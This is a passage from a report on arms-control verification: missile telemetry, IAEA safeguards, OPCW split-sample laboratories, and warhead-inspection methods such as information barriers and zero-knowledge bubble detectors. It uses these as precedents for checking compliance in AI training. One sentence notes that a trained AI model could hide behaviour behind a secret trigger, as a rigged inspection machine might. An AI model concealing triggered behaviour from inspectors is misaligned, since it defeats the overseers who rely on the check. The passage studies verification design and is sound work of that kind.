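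American intelligence needed the tapes because its own collection was incomplete. In a November 1990 memo, *Telemetry Signal Parameters*, the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, described what it could collect from Soviet tests as "adequate but not robust", both during a flight and from one launch to the next. The memo recommended exchanging tapes to supplement this collection. It also called for the Soviet Union to keep broadcasting at the same power and in the same way, so that American satellites could still pick up the signals.

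Even a partial intercept makes forgery risky. Suppose a state has to alter five separate passages of a tape to hide something, and its rival has intercepted 60 per cent of the flight. If the gaps are unpredictable, the chance that all five passages fall within them is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. In practice a forger could predict some gaps, since a ship's receiver can't pick up signals from a missile below its horizon. But the altered passages would also have to fit the rest of the flight. If the forger reduced the recorded acceleration by one metre per second squared for 60 seconds, the missile's final speed on the tape would be 60 metres per second lower than the speed measured by the rival's radar.

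A match proves only that the tape contains what the missile broadcast. The testing state could have rigged the instruments to broadcast false readings, but its engineers would still have needed the true readings, and START left few legal ways to transmit them secretly. Under New START, the state could have encrypted its important test launches and shared a recording of one that revealed little.

A government that publicly uses an intercept to show a mismatch also reveals which part of the signal it collected. This was the difficulty under SALT II. START reduced the problem by letting a recipient complain about gaps and poor quality visible on the tape itself.

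### A recipient with no receivers

A state without satellites, listening ships or radar would have gained much less from a START tape. It could have checked that the acceleration profile followed from the readings and that the readings were consistent with the laws of physics. But a country that builds long-range missiles can simulate a flight convincingly, and the recipient would have had no data of its own to compare with the tape. It might not have known whether it had received a tape from every test.

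The tape would still have had some value as a detailed statement that later evidence could contradict. A defector or another state's intercept might expose a forgery years later, and that risk could discourage lying. The recipient could also ask an ally with receivers whether the tape was genuine, but would then depend on the ally's honesty. The recipient couldn't publish the tape for independent experts to examine, because the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex to the protocol, allowed only the state that had supplied the tape to do so.

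The test ban network serves weaker states better in this respect, because its stations in many countries give every member evidence that the monitored state did not produce. A telemetry agreement could have provided similar evidence by letting the recipient install a receiver near the test range or send observers to watch the recording, as Open Skies members did on their flights. An AI developer's own logs would need a comparable outside check, but rivals could not get it by interception, because a data centre does not broadcast data about its work.

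## Inspectorates that analyse for their members: the IAEA and the OPCW

A government without its own satellites or receivers can get findings from an international inspectorate, whose trained staff have visited the sites. The IAEA checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the 1993 convention against chemical weapons, but it relies on laboratories in member states to analyse its most important samples.

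### Accounts, seals and swipes

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has accepted IAEA safeguards, the agency's name for its inspections and related checks. Each government must keep accounts of all its civilian nuclear material and report changes to the agency. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) puts the total at around 700,000 entries a year. Agency staff begin by matching entries against each other. If one plant reports sending fuel to another, the second plant should report receiving it.

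Inspectors then compare the plant's records with the material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520 left. If inspectors find 517, either three kilograms are missing or the measurements are slightly wrong, and statisticians work out whether measurement error could explain the gap.

Inspectors usually measure a random sample. In 2014 the agency aimed for a 90, 50 or 20 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. Suppose a government would have to empty at least ten of 200 containers to get enough material for a bomb. Inspectors who check 41 containers at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one, compared with 23 per cent if they check only five. A government could instead remove a little from every container, so inspectors also need to measure some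 containers very precisely.

Seals and cameras save IAEA inspectors from remeasuring the same material at every visit. Technicians at headquarters examine used metal seals, and analysts review the camera recordings for signs that somebody moved material. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge and can rely on its last measurement.

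Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect dust. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, so a laboratory can estimate from a few particles how enriched the uranium is. Particles at 60 per cent would not match a government's declaration that a plant enriches only to 5 per cent. Before questioning the government about a mismatch, staff check for mundane causes such as a mislabelled or contaminated sample.

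### What the Board receives

For each country, a team of IAEA staff combines the accounts and inspection results with satellite images, scientific papers and information from other governments. The team writes a report, which a division director approves and an internal committee reviews. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the conclusions for all countries to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, once a year.

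The IAEA's strongest finding about a country is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For other countries, the agency may conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, so the government might still have a secret stock. According to a European Union statement published by its diplomatic service, EEAS, 75 countries had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation for it. For 2024 the agency reached conclusions for 175 of 190 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had an outdated agreement for countries with little nuclear material, which severely restricts what inspectors can check.

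The Board does not routinely receive the accounts, camera recordings or laboratory data behind these conclusions. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the standard terms, which forbid the agency to pass safeguards information to any state. The agency may give the Board specific information about a country, but only as far as the agency's safeguards duties require. The inspected government receives statements about inspections on its territory.

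*The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) is an example of what the Board sees. In its summary, the agency told members that it could no longer draw the broader conclusion for one country, without naming the country or giving the reason. The report was restricted, so even this was not meant for the public.

### Why governments accept a finding they cannot check

When states negotiated these terms around 1970, governments and companies, particularly in West Germany and Japan, feared that inspectors would pass commercial secrets to foreign competitors. The standard agreement therefore limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. A government can ask inspectors to study sensitive design drawings at the plant so that no copies go to Vienna. It can also reject individual inspectors, a right that Iran used in 2023 to exclude several of the agency's most experienced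 staff.

The IAEA stores safeguards information on a separate computer network and restricts access to staff who need it. Employees promise to keep the information confidential even after they leave. An AI developer might find such promises less reassuring, since a single leak could expose a model's weights.

A host state and an inspectorate can also share a laboratory. Shimizu (2026), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, says that Japan and the IAEA jointly operate one at the Rokkasho plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors can have samples analysed there rather than sending every sample abroad.

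The agency also serves governments that have no nuclear laboratories. By June 2025, 191 countries had safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A small country on the Board receives the same annual conclusions as the United States, without building anything like a national data centre. Members still have some influence over the methods. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped the agency standardise its estimates of how quickly a government could make enough material for a bomb. Inspectors watch the quicker routes to that material more closely.

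Finally, a common inspectorate produces one finding on which governments can act together. After the 2020 event near Lop Nur, each government could choose the interpretation it preferred. IAEA members keep the right of final judgement and can still reject the official finding, but they have to argue against a specific report. For example, a Board document that the IAEA (2026) issued on Iran cites the Director General's report for its statement that inspectors could not verify a large amount of highly enriched uranium. Reaching agreement from 35 national analyses would be much slower.

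### Iran's dispute with the inspectors

Critics say that the IAEA depends too much on intelligence from governments with their own motives. The agency says that very little of the information it uses comes from third parties, and that it has checked that information and found some of it not credible. In March 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq, the agency told the UN Security Council that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States had supplied the documents. Baker notes that inspectors still need intelligence from governments to find secret sites.

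In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took swipe samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. Grossi told members in June 2025 that inspectors had later found such particles at two other undeclared locations (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and said that Iran had not given technically credible explanations.

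Israel told the inspectors where to look, but they collected the dust swipes themselves, which partly answers the objection about intelligence. Tips can still make scrutiny unequal, even if the agency treats every sample honestly, because a country with hostile neighbours and many foreign spies will be the subject of more tips than one with powerful allies.

On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran has since accused the agency of one-sided reporting and of failing to name the attacks as the main reason inspections were disrupted, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain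 and the United States call the agency's work professional, independent and impartial.

Members can't settle this argument by repeating the analysis. A Board member that suspected a laboratory error had a right to the Director General's account but not to the particle data. The agency does check its own work. Several layers of management review each country report, and auditors from outside the safeguards department examine the department's procedures. But the section that reviews the reports for quality is part of the department head's office. The agency doesn't always tell the Board as much as it could. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the June 2026 report on Iran gave much less detail about the location of the enriched uranium than Grossi had given in interviews.

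By November 2026 the IAEA had little new evidence to analyse. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that inspectors don't know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. They had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant. The four Western governments told the Board that the agency had been without continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

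Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The attacks explain why the inspections stopped, and Iran has some reason to fear that inspections could help its enemies find targets. But its refusal prevents anyone from verifying that the uranium is still in peaceful use.

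Iran also raised confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. It told the agency to ensure that nobody disclosed, misused or exploited the information the agency held (Stephanie Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). News coverage supports Iran's concern, since Reuters and the Associated Press had both seen the agency's confidential report by the day it went to members. A system that gave every member the inspectors' raw data would put far more information at risk, including the locations of material that two governments might bomb.

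### One chemical sample, two laboratories

The OPCW uses a single inspectorate to collect evidence but divides the laboratory work. If inspectors send a sample away for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to examine it. The inspected state has the right to keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate, so it can do its own analysis, but other members have no such right.

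Inspectors seal the sample containers on site and record everyone who handles them, which creates a chain of custody. The OPCW's own laboratory then divides the sample and sends portions to laboratories in different countries. According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, each laboratory receives three unidentified containers: the real sample, a control and a blank. The control contains a chemical that the OPCW has added, and the blank should contain none of the chemicals being tested for. A laboratory that reports a nerve agent in the blank has probably contaminated it, and one that finds nothing in the control may have missed something in the real sample too.

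The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended. In July 2019, there were 22 in 18 countries, also with four suspended, according to the OPCW (2019). The current list includes two laboratories each in China, Russia and the United States, and one in Iran, so the OPCW could send portions of the same sample to laboratories in rival states. Members can't easily tell whether it does, because the OPCW does not disclose which laboratories worked on a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. This secrecy makes it harder for governments to put pressure on the analysts, but members have to trust the OPCW to choose the laboratories well.

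To qualify, a laboratory needs international accreditation and must have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests. In its latest three, it needs three A grades, or two As and a B. It normally has to take a test at least once a year to keep its status.

In a typical test, a laboratory receives six samples and has 15 days to analyse them and report, according to conference slides by Atas. It gets an A if it identifies all the added chemicals with enough supporting data. It fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that isn't there, which is a sensible rule because a false result could start an international crisis. For the most recent test, 25 countries nominated 32 laboratories, according to the OPCW (2026). A South Korean laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers.

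Even well-equipped laboratories can miss the required standard. The published grades show that four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, did so over their latest three tests. The Japanese army's chemical school received two Cs and a B. Laboratories need a separate designation to analyse blood and urine samples. In Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons*, Australian government scientist Craig Brinkworth says that a laboratory must pass two consecutive tests to obtain this designation and loses it after any later failure.

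### The poison in Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. Britain then asked the OPCW to check their finding independently. An OPCW team collected environmental samples and took blood from the Skripals and a police officer who had also fallen ill.

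On 12 April the OPCW announced that its designated laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and that it was very pure. The OPCW put the chemical's name and structure in a confidential report that all members could read. The laboratories had not tried to establish who made the poison or who used it.

Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and one of its ingredients. The OPCW replied that its staff had put the ingredient in the control sample to test the laboratories, and that the ingredient had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. The Swiss laboratory had apparently detected it as it was supposed to. As with missile telemetry, a result could mislead people who didn't know what the data represented.

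Russia had also asked Britain for samples, but Britain refused. Russia's proposal for a joint investigation failed in the OPCW's executive council on 4 April, with 6 votes in favour, 15 against and 17 abstentions. Britain had invited the inspectors, so its own scientists could analyse the same material, while scientists in Russia, which Britain accused of the attack, could not. A Russian laboratory could have checked the identification, but a Russian denial might also have created a false impression of scientific doubt.

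Dividing a sample protects against some problems better than others:

| What may have gone wrong | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| One laboratory misidentified a chemical | The other laboratory's result |
| One laboratory invented or hid a result | The other laboratory's result |
| Dirty equipment contaminated a sample | The blank |
| A method missed small amounts | The control |
| Somebody planted the chemical before the inspectors came | Evidence from outside the laboratory |
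| Inspectors took samples from the wrong place | Evidence from outside the laboratory |

### The cylinders in Douma

On 7 April 2018, Syrian forces were attacking Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, when residents and medical workers reported a gas attack that killed dozens of people. Syria and its ally Russia said that their opponents had staged it. The Syrian government soon took control of the town, with Russian military police present. OPCW inspectors first reached one of the sites on 21 April, two weeks after the attack. They took samples and accepted others from witnesses, but had no control over how the witnesses' samples had been handled before then.

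The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon. The laboratories found no nerve agents but did find chlorine-containing compounds in samples from two buildings where yellow gas cylinders had come to rest. Chlorine use is hard to prove because the gas disperses, and some of the compounds it leaves behind can also come from bleach or treated wood.

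Two former OPCW inspectors disputed how the organisation had handled the evidence. In an assessment that later leaked, Ian Henderson, an engineer, wrote that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The other inspector complained that managers had rewritten a draft report and left out doubts about the evidence. He said that most of the chlorine compounds were present only in parts per billion, too little to justify singling out chlorine gas. Russia and Syria used both men's objections to argue that the OPCW had reached a political conclusion.

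The OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, responded in February 2020 that no evidence supported the two men's views. He said they had also lacked access to much of the investigation, which continued for months after their involvement ended. In January 2023, a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The team also examined the claim that the attack was staged and rejected it. Russia and the Syrian government of the time rejected the team's finding.

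The 2023 finding is the better supported of the two accounts because it draws on witnesses, computer models of the impacts and the spread of the gas, and new expert analysis. The agreement between two laboratories added little support, because both could correctly find the same compound on a piece of wood whether the cylinder fell from a helicopter or somebody carried it upstairs.

Nobody can examine the cylinders again, because the inspectors left them in Syrian custody and Syria told the OPCW in 2021 that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them. The OPCW had instructed Syria not to move them, but by then they were at another site. Sharing more data could still have helped with the argument about chemistry. OPCW proficiency tests cover which chemicals are present, not how much of each, so a pass is little evidence that a laboratory can measure concentrations well. If the OPCW had given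 members the concentrations and their margins of error, along with results from uncontaminated places nearby, outside chemists could have judged whether the traces were unusual.

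## Warhead inspection, where the raw measurement must stay secret

A government with nuclear weapons can't let foreign laboratories analyse a warhead as thoroughly as the OPCW can let them analyse a nerve agent, even if it wants other states to confirm that it is dismantling the warhead.

Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector that sorts the rays by energy produces a spectrum, which can show that a sealed container holds plutonium. But the spectrum may also reveal the exact mix of isotopes, and an image made with neutrons would show the shape of the warhead's parts. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, warn that such details could help others develop or improve nuclear weapons.

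In 1989 the Soviet Union invited independent American scientists to measure the gamma spectrum of one of its nuclear weapons, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026). Governments normally refuse to allow such measurements because they fear weakening their deterrent. Many experts also think the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits such disclosures, since it forbids nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons.

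American and Russian treaties have therefore required the two countries to destroy missiles and bombers but not warheads. Kowitt and colleagues point out that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an arms control agreement with another state. The evidence on how to do it comes from laboratory work and exercises.

### Inside an information barrier

The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative on 17 September 1996 (Nicholas 2023, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years*). They wanted the agency to verify plutonium and uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. They considered every possible method of measurement and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data (Shea 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). Converting the material into forms that revealed no secrets could have delayed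 inspections by decades.

They chose an information barrier, in which a machine makes the full measurement but shows inspectors only whether the object passed an agreed test. Russian engineers built one such machine, the AVNG, for plutonium. Operators put a container in a room that blocks radio signals and close the door. One detector records the gamma spectrum and another counts neutrons. A computer inside the barrier then works out whether the container holds plutonium, how much it holds, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons material.

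The computer compares these results with fixed thresholds and switches on a green or red light for each. According to *Testing the AVNG*, the container passed if it held plutonium, the mass was over 2 kilograms and the isotope ratio was below 0.1.

All three lights turn green for a container holding 3 kilograms of plutonium with a ratio of 0.06, and also for one holding 5 kilograms with a ratio of 0.04, so the inspector can't tell the two apart. Both sides have to fix the thresholds in advance, because an inspector who could reset the mass threshold after each measurement could work out the mass. Suppose the inspector knew that it was between 2 and 10 kilograms. Each result could halve the range, and five would give the mass to within 250 grams.

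Three green lights don't prove that the container holds a warhead, because a plain lump of weapons plutonium would also pass. A stricter test compares each object with a template, a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. They could choose the template from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) argues that such a warhead is likely to be real, because a country's deterrent depends on real warheads on its missiles. If the template is fake, matching it doesn't show that an object is a real warhead.

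### Tests in the United States, Russia and Britain

In the early 2000s, American laboratories demonstrated information barriers to Russian experts. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes a test that measured, among other things, the isotope ratio and age of the plutonium in a classified item. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, Russian visitors chose a sample for the Americans to measure again. They also saw how the system would shut itself down if anyone tried to breach the barrier, and could examine the equipment afterwards.

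By 2001 the Trilateral Initiative had a ninth draft of a model agreement and was considering specific sites in Russia and the United States. It ended in 2002 with no agreement in force, but the laboratories kept working. The Russian nuclear centre at Sarov built the AVNG under contract with Los Alamos National Laboratory, as Livke, Bulatov and colleagues explain.

American and Russian observers watched a demonstration of the complete AVNG in June 2009, according to *AVNG system demonstration*. The operators measured several multi-kilogram plutonium sources. In secure mode, the machine showed only the lights. In open mode, used for unclassified material, it displayed all the detector data so the observers could check that the lights matched. The demonstration showed that the two countries' laboratories could build such a machine together, but by then the countries had no agreement to use it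 for.

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the designers used no warhead secrets. The UK government (2010) reported that the two countries tested two prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British the inspectors.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the later work on the battery-powered device, which checked whether plutonium was present and whether its isotope ratio met an agreed threshold. In autumn 2012 the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then changed the analysis to make it more accurate. They tested the new version in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

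The samples at Dounreay weighed only hundreds of grams each, so a pass from this device would show that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, but not that it held enough for a weapon. Britain and Norway still called the device a research tool in 2015. They knew how it performed on known samples in a laboratory, but were working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

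### Protecting the secret and trusting the light

Los Alamos National Laboratory calls the host's check that nothing leaks "certification", and the inspector's check that the light shows the true result "authentication". *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and other American and Russian scientists, describes the two requirements as "seemingly contradictory". An inspector would like to bring a trusted machine and take it home afterwards to examine it. The host would worry that the machine contained a hidden transmitter, or that its memory still held the warhead's spectrum.

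The Trilateral Initiative gave priority to protecting the inspected country's secrets. Shea says the inspected country would have to manufacture and certify the equipment. The IAEA could not use its normal methods to check the equipment, and authentication remained the agency's hardest task.

One remedy is to design the machine together, as the American and Russian laboratories did. Luke's *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* stresses that the host and the inspectors have different requirements and may be adversaries. The British-Norwegian team wrote two versions of the software to see which would be easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily, and the other was in assembly code, which is closer to the machine's own instructions. But even a perfect joint design doesn't prove that the machine at the inspection site matches it.

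Inspectors can test the machine on the spot with samples that should pass and samples that should fail, and the Trilateral Initiative planned to supply both. A machine that always showed green would fail this test, but one with a hidden switch could behave correctly until the host brought in a fake warhead. A trained AI model could conceal similar behaviour. Inspecting the machine after use would help, but the host is least likely to allow this just after the machine has measured a real warhead.

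Simpler hardware leaves fewer places to hide a switch. Modern chips contain millions of components, many too small to inspect by X-ray. Kowitt and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to use computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger and better understood. Those computers still run software that somebody has to check, so the team built a device from about 500 separate electronic parts, with no processor or software. Inspectors can X-ray the parts or cut samples open, and only 15 of the parts carry the sensitive raw signal.

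Duplicates let the inspector learn about one machine by taking others apart. If the host supplies ten identical machines, the inspector can choose one to measure the warhead and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged a single machine, the inspector would have a one in ten chance of choosing it for the measurement, and would otherwise probably discover the rigging during dismantling. If the host rigged all ten, the inspector would find out only after the measurement but could then reject the result.

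Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector could instead supply *n* copies of the machine. The host would destroy all but two while checking them, and the two sides would use the remaining pair interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies, which is the chance that one particular pair survives. If a single bugged machine is enough to steal the secret, the chance that it survives is 2/*n*, or 20 per cent for ten copies. The host would need 200 copies to reduce that to 1 per cent, compared with 15 under the original formula.

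These remedies also depend on the inspectors understanding the site. In a 2010 exercise in Britain, the hosts withheld building plans and would not discuss how they had made the warhead container. The Norwegian inspectors couldn't tell whether the hosts might trick the radiation detector, and failed to develop a suitable inspection plan. An American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that participants can easily lose confidence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

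### A blank result from a matching warhead

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston looked for a way to avoid recording the secret. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, they argued that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder for either side to trust. They published their alternative in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

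The method uses bubble detectors, tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble. The tube needs no electronics, and the bubbles stay in the gel, so a second exposure adds more bubbles to those from the first.

When a beam of neutrons passes through a warhead onto a row of these tubes, the dense parts block more neutrons, so fewer bubbles form behind them. The resulting pattern would be a secret image of the warhead, so before the inspection the host privately exposes each tube to enough neutrons to produce the bubbles that would otherwise be missing.

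Suppose the two sides agree on a target of 1,000 bubbles per tube, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in the way:

| | Tube 1 | Tube 2 | Tube 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles behind the reference warhead (secret) | 300 | 600 | 450 |
| Bubbles the host adds beforehand (secret) | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| Total with a matching warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total with a fake that leaves 300, 750 and 450 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

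The matching warhead gives the inspector the same result as an empty beam would, while the fake shows up in the second tube. Real counts vary randomly, typically by about the square root of the total, which is 32 bubbles here. The fake's extra 150 bubbles are nearly five times that.

The variation in the totals must not reveal the secret either. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in the first tube every time, only the other 300 would vary, and the totals would typically vary by 17 bubbles instead of 32. An inspector who saw many measurements could then work out the missing part of the image. Preparing the tubes with real neutrons avoids this, because the number of added bubbles also varies at random.

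A dishonest host could prepare tubes to match the fake. For the fake above, the host would add 700, 250 and 550 bubbles, and the totals would all be 1,000. The inspector therefore receives two sets of tubes and decides at random which to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. If the host matched one set to each object, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of swapping them, and both objects would then give uneven results. After five rounds, each with new tubes and a new random choice, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to one in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

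Both sides count the bubbles and apply the agreed statistical test, so the inspectors don't have to rely on a device that shows only a coloured light. They can repeat the analysis themselves, as a test ban treaty member can with seismic recordings, but only because the host has removed the secret information from the data beforehand.

### Experiments and objections since 2014

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method with seven tubes and an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes. They used ten exposures of about four minutes each, for a target of roughly 1,200 bubbles per tube. The matching arrangement produced an even result. The team clearly detected three fakes: one with the left and right sides swapped, one with a steel cube added and one with a steel cube removed.

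A fake with one steel cube replaced by an aluminium one was harder to detect. A genuine item would produce a result at least that uneven about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the fake would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject only results with a probability below 1 per cent. Four times as many bubbles would probably make the difference obvious, but the exposures would take about 160 minutes instead of 40.

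After a measurement, the inspectors could choose some of the tubes, have them pressurized to turn the bubbles back into droplets, and expose them again to check that they worked. They could also take unused tubes home. This is an advantage over a computer that may still hold secret data. But the experiment used only one neutron energy and one viewing angle, and no nuclear material.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, reviewed the proposal. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could be useful with other instruments too. However, they objected that the inspectors need a genuine reference warhead at every inspection and have to guard it between inspections. Without one, the host could produce a perfect set of matches by presenting identical empty containers.

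They also found that the secret is safe only if the inspection goes as planned. In the example above, if the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the host's 700, 400 and 550 bubbles and could subtract them from 1,000 to recover the secret image. If the inspector tested an empty container to confirm that the system rejects fakes, the totals would be 1,700, 1,400 and 1,550, and subtracting 1,000 from each would also reveal the host's numbers. Even a slight misalignment could leak information gradually over many inspections.

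Marleau and colleagues suggested mixing the results so that nobody could tell which count came from which tube. This would remove the image, though they weren't sure it would remove every clue. They also suggested that the host keep the tubes and the results, which would make it much harder for the inspectors to check the analysis later.

A zero-knowledge proof in cryptography normally convinces only the person who took part, because others know that person could have invented the record afterwards. The reviewers noted that in arms control, other governments may also want proof, including proof that the host and the inspector didn't collude. Those governments could repeat the calculation from the bubble counts, but they wouldn't know whether the inspector had chosen the tubes at random.

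Later experiments used neutrons that particular isotopes absorb strongly. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that this method could distinguish materials as well as shapes. The host puts a foil of secret composition in the beam with each warhead, so the inspector sees only the combined absorption. If it corresponds to 10 grams of uranium-235 in the beam's path, the warhead might account for 7 grams and the foil for 3, or the other way round, but the inspector still learns that the warhead accounts for no more than 10.

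Kowitt and colleagues combined such a foil with their 500-part device. Neutrons of different energies take different times to reach the detector, and the device counts only those that arrive within a time window the two sides have chosen. The team compared the count rate in a window where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons with the rate in one where it doesn't. The ratio of the two rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference was six times the statistical uncertainty.

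The tests used flat plates as targets, which are much simpler than a warhead, and haven't yet included plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The proposal for checking the hardware also leaves out the detector, cables and power supply, where somebody could still hide a modification.

### A neural network as warhead inspector

Chinese scientists have proposed using AI to avoid the need for a reference warhead (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*). In their simulation, a neutron source makes uranium-235 split, and the neutrons released pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes. The host fills 60 per cent of the holes in a secret pattern that scrambles the image. A neural network then estimates from the neutron counts whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The host and the inspectors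 would train the network together and seal it before use.

In the simulations, loose pieces of uranium passed as a warhead if they had the same total mass and enrichment. The team treats this as evidence that the network doesn't depend on secret design details. But a host could present spare uranium and keep the warhead. The network would then verify a stock of material, much as the AVNG did, but not that a weapon had been dismantled.

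Joint training may also undermine secrecy. If the host supplies real designs, the inspectors could learn them before the inspection. If the two sides use only public designs, the network might wrongly reject a real warhead. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the project's team had managed to train and test the system with sensitive data, but still had to convince Chinese military leaders that it would keep their secrets and persuade other countries to adopt it.

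In *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, Turturica and Iancu (2023) proposed a neural network that would analyze encrypted measurements. This could keep the data secret during analysis, but inspectors would still need to know that the measurements were genuine and that the network's results were correct.

These warhead systems are the closest tested precedent for a joint AI verifier, because rivals would rely on one trusted device to analyse data that only the host may see. Their task is much narrower than deciding whether an AI project kept an agreement, which might require a verifier to read code and training records, judge the developer's explanations, and notice what was missing. Inspectors could test the AVNG with a few samples on either side of each threshold, but nobody could assemble a similarly complete set of honest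 and dishonest AI projects.

For AI, the warhead methods are more promising for narrow checks, such as repeating a computation inside a trusted cluster to see whether it matches the declared result. Having inspectors choose at random which pieces to check would also help, since a developer who doesn't know the choice in advance has to report every piece accurately. States would need experience with such checks before relying on them for anything important. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Information barriers have not been tried under a treaty in the three decades since the Trilateral Initiative began.

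## What counts as raw data when monitoring AI training and compute use

States have to decide which AI records to collect before they decide which to share and which to examine behind a barrier. This choice was fairly easy for the test ban network, because seismologists everywhere can read a seismogram. But a data centre produces many kinds of record, from the number of chips in the building to the contents of a partly trained model. Most of these have already been processed by software or can't be understood without extra information.

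Roughly speaking, the records that could prove the most about a training run would also most help a rival copy it.

### Chip registries and satellite images

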